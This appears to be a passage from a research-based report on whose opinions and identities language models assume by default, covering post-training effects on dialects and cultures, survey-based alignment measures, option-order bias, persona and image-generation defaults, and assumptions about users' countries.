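Ryan and colleagues measured how post-training affected different groups of users by comparing 7-billion-parameter open models, built on Llama 2 and Mistral, at successive stages of training. In one test, a model read the transcript of a word-guessing game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English and had to name the secret word. Before post-training, the models were right only 5–8% of the time, with little difference between dialects. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example replies, raised one Mistral model's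 accuracy by 29 percentage points for American English, 20 for Nigerian and 15 for Indian. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17. The later stage, which trains on raters' comparisons of replies, changed much less, so the example replies probably contributed more to the gap in these models.

Results for other languages were better than the researchers expected. One of the fine-tuning datasets, Tülu, was meant to be in English, but 13% of it turned out to be in other languages. The model trained on it improved at reading comprehension in all nine languages tested. But on a second test, which involved finding answers in a passage, all the chat models got worse in Bengali. The Tülu data contained only 71 Bengali examples.

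On survey questions, post-training moved answers closer to American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. One result from Ryan and colleagues is evidence against the reward models being the cause. They used the reward model behind a chat model called Starling to score opinions about countries, such as which one has the best flag. Its ranking closely matched that of Americans in a 2023 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.85. But the finished Starling model did not reproduce this ranking and stayed close to the other models built on Mistral. A bias in the reward model may have little effect on subjects that never come up in training.

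These are small models from 2023, but later models also lacked variety. In 2025, Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues surveyed representative samples totaling 15,000 people in five countries and found that people's preferences varied significantly more than the responses of 21 leading models.

### Asking more people

The same 2025 project found that candidate replies tend to be alike when a model writes them all. Hiring more raters does not solve this, because raters who want something different have no way to say so. The researchers therefore prompted models to write contrasting candidates and used these to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons by people in the United States, Brazil, India, France and Italy. Reward learning picked up differences between groups better when the candidates differed more.

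PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, covers more countries but has fewer participants. Some 1,500 people from 75 countries held about 8,000 conversations with 21 models and scored the replies. The dataset links each score to a profile of the person who gave it, so a developer can check whether a pooled score hides disagreement between groups. Its samples for the United States and United Kingdom match census figures, but it has too few participants to represent most of the other countries.

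Recruiting a broad pool of raters doesn't ensure that their ratings are meaningful. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a PRISM participant who scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The paper also analyses PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

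Ghafouri and colleagues report that dropping the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix simulates panels of five raters. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts and panels from the less consistent half on 11, so the 18.6% may combine the two. The consistent raters were also stricter, by 13 points on average. Removing the others would therefore make an assistant more cautious as well as reduce the noise in its data.

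The people removed may have had real preferences. The researchers counted raters as inconsistent if their scores within a theme, such as privacy, varied a lot compared with their scores overall. Someone who distinguishes carefully between mild and serious invasions of privacy could fail that test. Demographic traits barely predicted who failed, so dropping these raters would probably not exclude one particular group. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether dropping them would improve a reward model.

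### Giving more than one answer

Even with perfect data showing that a population is split 65% to 35%, a developer must still decide how the assistant should answer, because a chat assistant normally shows one reply. Research on pluralistic alignment, which aims to make models serve people who disagree, offers three main options. The assistant can set out the range of reasonable views in a single reply. It can take on a particular group's perspective when asked. Or it can vary its answers from one run to the next in proportion to the split in the population.

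These suit different uses. Google's documentation for the first Gemini says that the model should offer several perspectives where no consensus exists, which may help someone looking for information. Doing so would spoil a survey, since most respondents to a multiple-choice question pick an answer rather than summarise the debate. A silicon sample needs the other two together, because the answers given under each demographic profile should vary as much as those of real people who fit it.

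Some methods change how training combines the ratings. In jury learning, which Coyne discusses, the system models each rater separately, and whoever uses it decides which groups sit on the "jury" and in what proportions, which at least makes the choice visible. Slocum and colleagues instead split the penalty for drifting from the starting model into two parts, so that a developer can control the variety of answers separately from their closeness to that model. At one setting, the assistant's answers split in the same proportions as the raters, apart from the starting model's influence.

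They tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and asking it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. After standard preference training, the model often named the doctor Amelia and gave the doctor the same relationship to the patient. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made the stories more varied but also produced strings of nonsense. Their method increased variety with much less damage.

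Quality fell as the answers approached a proportional split, and an intermediate setting gave the best results. Noise in the ratings may be one reason. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the Anthropic data that Slocum and colleagues used for training, and researchers think much of this disagreement was random error. A model that reproduced every split would also reproduce those errors.

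## Measuring whose opinions a model gives when no identity is set

Researchers can find out whose opinions a model gives by default without seeing its training data. They choose a survey that people have already answered, ask the model the same questions with no persona prompt, and compare its answers with those of each group of respondents. The group with the closest answers is a candidate for the model's default human, at least on the subjects the survey covers.

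### From a survey to a score

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) turned this procedure into a public test, OpinionQA. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans, along with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The researchers give the model a question with lettered options and record the probability it assigns to each letter as the next token. They exclude refusals and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

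Survey options often have an order, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", and an answer that is one step off is a smaller error than one that is three steps off. Some common measures of the gap between two distributions, such as total variation (half the sum of the gaps for each option), ignore this, so Santurkar and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance. It is the least work needed to turn the model's distribution into the group's, counting how much probability has to move and how many steps it moves. For N options in order,

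W = |M₁ − G₁| + … + |M_(N−1) − G_(N−1)|

where M_j is the model's total probability for the first j options and G_j is the share of the group that chose one of them. The largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score for a question is

score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

A score of 1 is a perfect match, and the overall score is the average over all questions.

Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.9, while the shares in one group are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. After the first, second and third options, the running totals are 0, 0 and 0.1 for the model and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the group. The gaps add up to 0.9, so the score is 1 − 0.9/3 = 0.70. For a group with the shares reversed (0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1), the gaps add up to 1.9 and the score is about 0.37.

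### The early results

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now obsolete. Each of the 60 demographic groups was closer in its opinions to the American population as a whole than any of the models. Most models' opinions matched the population's about as well as Democrats' and Republicans' opinions on climate change match each other.

Models with only pretraining gave opinions closest to those of moderate, lower-income, and Protestant or Catholic people. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback came closest to liberal, educated and wealthy people, but mostly because they matched everyone less well, and conservatives least of all. The pretrained model davinci scored 0.774 for similarity to liberals and 0.772 for similarity to very conservative people, while text-davinci-003, trained with human feedback, scored 0.721 and 0.661.

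The scores were lower mainly because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. Its answers approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, which is more uniform than the views of actual Democrats. AI21's model trained with human feedback stayed close to the pretrained ones, so such training does not always have this effect.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to other countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. By default, an Anthropic model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The model's answers were also far more concentrated on one option than people's were. When asked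 to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

*Which Humans?* (Atari et al., 2023) compared models with people on psychological measures. According to *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026), the models' answers were outliers among data from many societies and most resembled those of WEIRD populations. A model's answers can therefore be closer to those of WEIRD people than to anyone else's without being very close to them.

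Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five OpenAI models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, after telling each model that it was "an average human being". The map reduces answers to ten survey questions to two dimensions. One runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and gender equality, and the other from traditional values, which stress religion and authority, to secular ones. GPT-4o landed 0.20 units from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, but 4.10 from Jordan and 3.95 from Ghana. Because the prompt asked for an average person, a result this close to Finland is stronger evidence of a skewed default human than the same result from a bare question would be.

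### The default in newer models

The same lean appears in models from 2025 and 2026. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma-4-31B to answer as a typical human, and its answers fell in the map's Catholic European zone.

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four recent models (GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash) how "a population of adults" would answer, without naming a country. On a differently scaled version of the map, the estimates were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from the positions of 40 real countries. The average country is 0.40 units from the map's centre, so guessing the world average would have been closer.

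A model's default opinions can be closer to those of other countries than to those of the country where it was built. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared the opinions of models including GPT-5 and the Chinese DeepSeek-R1 with those of people in 66 countries, using the same score as OpinionQA. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest with countries such as the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) and lowest with Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). Its score with China was 0.817.

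Abels and colleagues propose having a model simulate many real people instead of one "typical human". They take individual respondents from the World Values Survey and turn each person's answers to the map's questions into a short description of their values. The model then answers other questions as each person, and the researchers average the results. Across 12 models and ten countries, this usually predicted national averages better than naming the country or giving demographic details, with the largest gains in countries such as Ghana. Because the method needs survey data from each country, it can extend a survey to new questions but can't replace the survey.

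The answers still varied less than people's. Raising the temperature spreads them out, but it also tends to pull the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues therefore add a correction. If an option has original probability p_k and position r_k on the scale, its new probability is proportional to

p_k^(1/T) × e^(β r_k)

They chose β to keep the average answer the same and estimated T from questions other than the one being tested. The resulting spread of answers was much closer to the spread of human answers.

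### What models know about other countries

Tao and colleagues found that naming a country brought GPT-4o's answers closer to that country's values than its default answers were for 71% of countries, and reduced the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57. Jordan's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But when GPT-4o portrayed a Finn, its distance from Finnish values rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

How the prompt brings in the country also matters. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey under 13 combinations of language and country. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the models' answers to the human ones, compared with asking in English without naming a country. With that baseline prompt, the distance between the models' answers and the human ones was between 0.31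 and 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Local language only | User is from the country | Answer as someone from there | Predict what someone from there would answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Every model except Claude did better when asked for a prediction than when asked to play a part. The gains look small partly because each model gave only one answer per question, which cannot match a divided population. If a country splits evenly between yes and no, the distance is 0.5 whichever answer the model gives. Gemini's result is also less certain than it looks, because the model gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction prompts.

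Studies disagree about whether changing the language of the questions helps. It did little in this experiment, and Durmus and colleagues had found that asking questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make their model's answers most similar to those of people who speak those languages. However, Liu and colleagues (2025) report improvements in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. For example, DeepSeek-R1's score with China rose from 0.817 to 0.850. They showed models five examples and then asked them to write out percentages, which may partly explain the disagreement.

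Models do much better when they estimate a whole country's answers instead of giving one person's. When Daryani and colleagues asked for percentages, naming the country brought the four models to within 0.15 to 0.24 units of its latest surveyed position. The average error was 0.09 for Iran but 0.40 for Thailand, and four of the five countries with the largest errors were in East and Southeast Asia.

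The same models track change badly. When the prompt named a country and a year, their answers generally moved in the right direction over time, but for the ten countries with the clearest trends, they captured only 45% to 68% of the change. Six countries had reversed course, and the four models reproduced the reversal in only four of 24 cases. Without a year in the prompt, their answers for a country best matched a survey taken on average 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one. Naming the latest year barely helped. A good match with the last survey therefore doesn't show that synthetic respondents can track how opinion is shifting.

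Models may also do well on the cultural map partly because it is so well studied, as Abels and colleagues point out. Everyday norms are a harder test. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, who judged how appropriate 15 behaviours are in each of ten situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro underestimated the differences between societies by more than half.

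The models were also poor at telling which societies were stricter. For the average situation, their estimates had a correlation of 0.23 to 0.33 with the survey. They did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about behaviour that some find vulgar. Prompts in the local language helped a little. None of the models reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

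### Answers that depend on the order of the options

All these comparisons assume that a model's answer reflects what the question asks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested this on 43 models with 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. They shuffled the options and measured how often a model chose the label "A" beyond what chance would give:

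A-bias = average probability of "A" over all orders − 1/k

where k is the number of options. All the models had a substantial bias, and it was strongest in the small ones. Reversing "male" and "female" could make GPT-2 seem to represent a mostly female population.

People are also sensitive to the order of answer options, so survey researchers sometimes reverse it. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) applies the same test to models, for example by listing "nothing at all" before "a lot" in a question about how much the respondent knows. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say its results suggest that models' biases are generally unlike people's.

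Averaging over all orders removes the bias, but the pretrained models then gave nearly equal probability to every option, whatever the question. Models with further training varied more. GPT-4's answers were the closest to the census, but even they were closer to it than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

A model that spreads its answers evenly will score best with whichever group is most evenly divided. In the worked example above, a model that gave each option 25% would score 0.83 against both groups, even though the groups lean in opposite directions. That is higher than the 0.70 scored by the model that shares the first group's leaning. In the Pew polls, the most evenly divided groups included people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, the groups that pretrained models had seemed to represent. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models had seemed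 to represent poorly, were among the least evenly divided.

Santurkar and colleagues had checked that their results held when the options were reordered, but reordering does not remove this effect. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in the opinion surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, so it is not limited to census questions, which are arguably unfair to a model because it has no sex or health insurance.

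The effect also explains why DeepSeek-R1 matched Mongolia so well, a result that surprised Liu and colleagues (2025). In *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026), the same researchers found that Mongolia ranked second of 66 countries for another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, which was trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly across the options, so random answers would also match them well. A table of "most represented" groups should therefore include the score of a model that answers at random.

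### Wording and refusals

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the cultural map study with 12 models and varied the prompt's tone. A friendly or combative tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units on the map, about the average distance between GPT-4o and a country in the original study. Qwen2.5-3B hardly moved. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rating of how justifiable homosexuality is, on a ten-point scale, changed under 25 of 29 alternative prompts, though usually not by much.

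They also calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

ratio = (variation between runs + variation between prompts) / variation between models

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, meaning the noise was larger than the typical difference between models. This is a good reason to doubt that one model is more Dutch or more Swedish than another, but a weaker reason to doubt that the models lean the same way, since models with the same default would differ little and so have a high ratio. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place were on the self-expression side of the map.

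They could not place the other two models because each refused to answer some questions. Llama3.1-8B never answered the ones about homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic speakers, would not answer the one about national pride. These questions are among the best at distinguishing countries, so leaving them out would remove much of what the map measures.

### What a model chooses, writes and estimates

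Reading the probabilities a model assigns to "A" through "D" forces a choice that it might avoid in conversation. Wang and colleagues (2024), cited by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, found that these probabilities often do not match the answers that chat models write. When Durmus and colleagues let their model write freely about sex between unmarried adults, it chose "depends on the situation" and added that, as an AI system, it had no personal beliefs on such issues, a caveat that the multiple-choice score leaves out.

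Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, avoided the forced choice by extracting a number from whatever the model wrote. They put questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models 20 times each, with no persona or system prompt. Refusals ranged from under 1% of replies for Mistral Large to 21% for Claude Opus 4.7, whereas Santurkar and colleagues had seen rates as low as 1–2% in multiple-choice tests.

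They then compared each model's most frequent answers with those of about 50,000 people in 30 countries. The models agreed more with people who were richer, better educated and less religious. Because this study used no lettered options, a tendency to choose "A" cannot explain its results. The differences were modest, though. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.051 higher for Protestants than for Muslims and Orthodox Christians, and 0.090 higher for Swedes than for Bulgarians.

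Even with free text, choosing the middle of the scale can raise a model's agreement score, because the middle is never very far from anyone's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which had the highest overall agreement, both tended to do this. Wightman and colleagues found that some groups' preference for extreme answers did not explain the main differences between groups.

A third method is to ask the model to state what percentage of people would choose each option. Liu and colleagues (2026) compared these stated percentages with the probabilities that determine the model's own answer. Without a persona, the two gave the same most likely answer for only 56% to 68% of questions, depending on the model. When the prompt named a country, the stated percentages scored 0.84 to 0.88 against real opinion, and the answer probabilities scored 0.77 to 0.80. The answer probabilities scored lower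 mainly because they were too concentrated on one or two options.

A model can therefore estimate roughly how a country is divided and still fail to reproduce that division when it answers. This matters for silicon sampling because a company might validate a model by asking it for percentages, then build a panel by having it answer thousands of times. The panel's answers would come from probabilities the company had not validated. Liu and colleagues suggest a weighted mix of the two distributions that keeps the model's most likely answer in most cases. In their tests, agreement on that answer rose from 72% to 96%, but the average error against human opinion grew from 29% to 34%.

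### A default that is only roughly Western

Much of this evidence, but not all of it, supports calling the default human "Western" or "American". Eriksson and colleagues asked four models to rate everyday behaviour without naming a society. Three of the models gave ratings closest to their own ratings for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. The match with real Americans was weaker. When the researchers compared these default ratings with what people in 90 societies had actually said, Americans ranked between 4th and 24th closest, depending on the model.

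The lean also varies by topic and model. OpenAI's early models gave liberal answers on most topics but conservative ones on religion. When Daryani and colleagues named a country, GPT-5.5, Claude and Qwen placed it too far towards self-expression values, but Gemini did not. On the scale from traditional to secular values, Qwen placed countries too far towards secular, and the other three placed them slightly too far towards traditional.

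The groups that agree most with a model are also not always the people who seem most likely to have written its training text. In the European data, both the people who spent the most time online and those who spent the least agreed with the models more than average. People on farms or in the countryside agreed with them more than people in big cities did. Whether young or old people agreed more depended on the model.

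Building a model in a different country does not reliably change whose opinions it gives. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) compared small models from the United States, Poland and China, using personas from the three countries. None did best on its own country, and the Chinese model's worst result was for China. That model was also much smaller than the other two, which may have contributed.

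### From survey answers to ordinary use

A survey score describes how a model answers survey questions. People's answers to the World Values Survey correlate with some of their behaviour, but Tao and colleagues warn against assuming that a model's answers also correlate with its behaviour. Users ask an assistant to draft a complaint, explain a diagnosis or settle an argument far more often than they ask it to rate abortion from 1 to 10. These requests often come in a long conversation and under a system prompt that the survey test left out.

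A model's opinions can still affect such tasks. Tao and colleagues suggest that a model leaning towards self-expression values could make people's emails convey more trust or more support for gender equality than they intended. Their study did not test this, and Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether the liberal lean they measured would appear in dialogue. A company that wants to know whether its writing assistant makes Jordanian customers' emails express values more typical of Dutch people would have to examine the emails.

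## Measuring which person a model imagines or assumes

Users often leave details out of their requests, such as what "a person" in a picture should look like or which country's tax deadline they want. The system has to fill these in, so researchers can study its default human by recording what it adds. These requests are closer to everyday use than survey questions are.

### Asking for a person and counting who appears

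The simplest test is to ask a model for a person many times without describing one. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) did this with two commercial image generators, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available in late January 2026. The prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by the word "photorealistic". Each generator received each prompt 400 times, which produced 3,200 images in total.

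Software estimated the sex, ethnicity and age of each face. To measure skin tone, Balestri's program first corrected the colours using the background of the image, because warm lighting can make a face look darker. It then masked out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth, and sorted the remaining pixels into four groups by colour. It averaged the largest groups and matched the result to the nearest shade on standard scales, including the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

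The software classified about 96% of the people from both generators as white. It found no Black or Asian people among Gemini's 1,600 images, and 38 Black and 6 Asian people among GPT's. Gemini produced 94% women, while GPT produced 71% men. Pooling them gives 61.5% women, a mild skew that neither generator showed. GPT's results also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. "A human being" produced a man 99% of the time, but "someone" did so 27.5% of the time.

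The skin measurements make the 96% figure less certain for Gemini. GPT's average shade for each prompt was between 3.4 and 3.9 on the Monk scale, while Gemini's ranged from 4.2 to 5.1. For "a person", 71% of Gemini's images fell into the two middle types of the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to describe how skin reacts to sun. Some of these people might not look white to a human viewer. But Balestri noticed that the generators often showed women wearing blush and warm make-up, which the program would have measured as darker skin.

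In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five text models, all from 2024 or earlier, the answers to a 24-question personality test and asked them to describe the person behind the answers, including age, gender, race, religion, politics, job and home. Each model did this ten times for each of 826 sets of answers. GPT-4o had generated the answers from profiles based on a group that was 79% female and about 19 years old on average.

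The invented people were older than that, averaging 28 to 32. Most lived in large American cities such as Chicago and New York, and London was the only city outside the United States that appeared often. None were Muslim or Jewish. Their gender and race varied by model, as with the image generators.

| System | Women | Men | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | 94% | 6% | 96% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 29% | 71% | 97% |
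| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 9% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 45% | 99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 9% | 62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 78% | 99% |

Most of the remaining GPT-4o personas were non-binary (29% of all its personas), and 35% of Claude's were Asian. The two Llama models produced mostly Christian personas, while the other three models produced mostly agnostic ones.

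Models associate personality with demographics, so a personality test is not quite a neutral prompt. Amidei and colleagues changed the test answers to give every persona the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of non-binary personas rose from 29% to 89% with GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% with Claude. The researchers know of no work linking the trait to gender identity. A design team that asks for a set of "difficult customers" might get a similar stereotype even if it never mentions gender.

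Newer models also often invent details about users, although the evidence concerns personal details and not demographics. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, three facts about a user and set them tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's apartment. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims about the user had no support in the three facts. On average, 31% of claims were invented outright and about 10% relied on stereotypes. Some invention was unavoidable, since nobody can describe an apartment from a job and two hobbies without making things up, but the rate was still 27% for the gift task.

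### Adding an identity and measuring the change

Another way to find a model's default is to ask it the same question without assigning it an identity, and again with each of several identities. The identity that changes the answer least is the best guess at the default. For example, if the model already answers like a middle-aged person, telling it to answer as one should change little.

Tan and Lee (2025), in *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, applied this to 100 invented scenarios between two people, Alex and Blake. In half of them Blake had power over Alex, for example as a supervisor deciding whether Alex could present a project to senior management. The model wrote Blake's reply, first with no demographic details and then with details for both people. The researchers converted each reply into a list of 768 numbers summarising its meaning. They measured the distance between the replies with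 and without the details as 1 minus their cosine similarity, the measure Bailey and colleagues used to compare words. A distance of 0 means the meaning has hardly changed.

The paper tested GPT-4o mini and four small open models. In all five, the reply changed least when Blake was non-disabled. The same was true of middle-aged, native-born and atheist in four models, and of white, politically centrist and average-looking in three. The abstract also lists "male", but the evidence for that is weaker, because replies changed least in two models when Blake was a man and in two when Blake was a woman. The male default is clearer for Alex, the person the model was addressing.

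When the speakers had unequal power, the distances varied 3% to 42% more between identities in four of the five models, and less in the fifth. Testing only conversations between equals may therefore underestimate how much identity matters in places like a bank or a clinic.

This method measures the default only indirectly, because the size of a change also depends on what the model associates with the label. When one model had to write Blake as an old person speaking to a young one, Blake began calling Alex "honey" and "kid". The distance was large, but part of it came from a caricature of old age, so it doesn't show that the model's usual replies are far from what real old people would say.

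The opposite error can also occur, making a group look closer to the model's default than it is. Suppose a model given no identity rates a message 2.0 for offensiveness on a five-point scale. Real members of some group rate it 2.6 on average, but the model has little information about them and answers 2.1 when told to answer as one. Assigning the identity changes the model's rating by only 0.1, although the group's real average differs from the default rating by 0.6.

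*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) used both methods on the same texts and got different results for Claude. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated messages for offensiveness and politeness, and their ratings were compared with those of people whose demographics were known. Without an identity, both models were further from Black raters than from white ones, by about 0.2 points for offensiveness and 0.15 for politeness. The second method measured how much the ratings changed when the models played a rater of each race. Playing a Black rater changed GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings by 0.22 points, compared with 0.18 for a white rater. For Claude the changes were 0.15 and 0.16, so this method showed no clear racial default.

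For non-binary people, the error was in the opposite direction. Playing a non-binary person changed GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings by 0.29 points, the most of any gender, but real non-binary raters disagreed with the model no more than men did. That result is based on only 124 ratings.

Schäfer and colleagues also tested details that should not matter, such as a zodiac sign, a house number and a favourite colour. These sometimes changed the ratings as much as demographic details did, or more. Any extra text can change an answer, so a study needs irrelevant details as a baseline before it can attribute a change to identity. The researchers concluded that neither model had one clear default persona and that demographics explained little of the disagreement between models and people.

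A test of a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, had similarly mixed results. Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, asked it to complete sentences such as "Time is like ..." for five concepts, with or without a named country. They checked whether the metaphors with no named country were closer in meaning to the American ones than to those for Japan, China, India or Brazil. In six of the 20 comparisons they were closer to the American metaphors, in two they were closer to the other country's, and in 12 there was no significant difference. The model's caricatures of other countries may explain some of the six American results. In 17 of 20 attempts at an Indian metaphor for death, it wrote about a clay pot breaking and the air inside rejoining the sky, an image that would be far from almost any default.

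### Asking questions with a different answer in each country

Location is easier to test because many questions have a known correct answer in each country. The mistakes can also be costly. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, cite a report that accountants had to correct AI advice during the 2026 tax season because it applied American tax rules to Canadians.

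Models usually give answers that don't suit the user's country because they don't know where the user is, not because they lack the facts. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, with questions such as which mobile carriers are reliable. When the models had no information about the user, 8% to 11% of their answers suited the user's country, and most answers assumed the United States or another Western country. When the researchers stated the country, 99% to 100% of answers suited it. The 8% to 11% figure can't be read as a success rate for real users, because it depends on which countries the researchers chose, and general answers did not count as suitable.

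If a user writes in Korean, the model has a clue. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, tested how well 32 models use it. They translated 44 questions, such as what the emergency number is and who the first president was, into 12 languages and collected the correct answers for 49 places where people speak them. For the 11 languages other than English they calculated

US lean = share of replies containing the US answer − share expected by coincidence

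The second term is necessary because countries sometimes share an answer. For example, the dataset gives the legal drinking age as 21 in both Indonesia and the United States. On average, 50% of replies contained the US answer, but coincidence would explain 26%, leaving a lean of 24 percentage points. The lean ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4.

Far fewer replies would have misled anyone. In 17.5%, the model gave the right local answer and added the American one, as when a question in Korean about "my" international dialling code produced the codes for South Korea, the United States and Japan. In another 8.7%, it gave an answer that is right in only some of the countries where people speak the language. For example, it answered a question in Spanish about the emergency number with 911, which works in Mexico but is not Spain's number. The American answer replaced the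 local one entirely in only 6.5% of replies.

Mor-Lan and colleagues compared open models before and after post-training and found that the tuned versions leaned further towards the United States in every model family. The tuned versions also listed more answers per question. The two increases had a correlation of 0.95, which suggests that tuned models cover more possibilities and tend to include the United States among them.

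A user's language can also lead a model to assume the wrong country. Wang and Suresh gave seven models from American and Chinese developers 60 short phrases about law and public services, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", in English and Mandarin. When instructed to give a single answer, the models described American rules in 74.5% of English replies and China's rules in 53.3% of Mandarin replies. All seven models showed the pattern, so for these questions the user's language mattered more than where the developer was based. A Mandarin speaker in Germany who asks about unemployment insurance could easily get the wrong country's rules.

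Without that instruction, the models settled on a single country less often. Those from American developers gave American rules for 29% of the English phrases and otherwise mostly compared several countries or kept to general principles. They still gave China's rules for 43% of the Chinese phrases. Real users write fuller questions than these phrases, which might give a model more clues.

*Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) offers some evidence that a model assumes the patient is in the United States when the prompt is in English. It measures how often a model recommends the emergency room, with 30 replies for each condition. Adding a sentence that placed the patient in the United States raised the rate from 0% to 73% in Hindi and from 20% to 97% in Chinese, but only from 30% to 40% in English. The small change in English suggests that the model had already assumed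 that location. But this inference is indirect, like the one about identities, and it is weakened by the fact that even with the location stated, the rate in English was lower than in any of the other five languages. Something besides the assumed country must therefore differ between the languages.

A finished product may also receive the user's approximate location from their internet connection. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, separated the effects of language and location by asking ChatGPT from four cities in August 2026 to recommend accounting software for freelancers. Every reply to a question in the local language named local suppliers, but none of the 12 replies to English questions from Tallinn and Istanbul did. In two of the English replies in Tallinn, ChatGPT stated that the user was in Estonia and would need to meet its tax rules, then recommended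 only foreign products. When asked in Turkish from Berlin, it mostly recommended German suppliers and described them in Turkish.

These numbers come from only six replies per combination, and Żatuchin is affiliated with a company, Rankfor.AI. The effect disappeared for project management software, where no reply in any language named a local supplier. Żatuchin suspects that the difference comes from national regulation of accounting. For four of six kinds of software, the top recommendation changed when the same question was repeated, so a single screenshot is poor evidence of what a system assumes.

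### What "a person" should look like

To call a default skewed, a tester has to say what it should have been. Sometimes the choice of standard hardly matters. Women are about half of the population in the world and in most countries, so 94% women and 71% men are both skewed whether the standard is one of those populations or an even split. A sample that is 96% white is far above the white share of the population in the world and in the United States, where about 58% of people described themselves as white and not Hispanic in the 2020 census.

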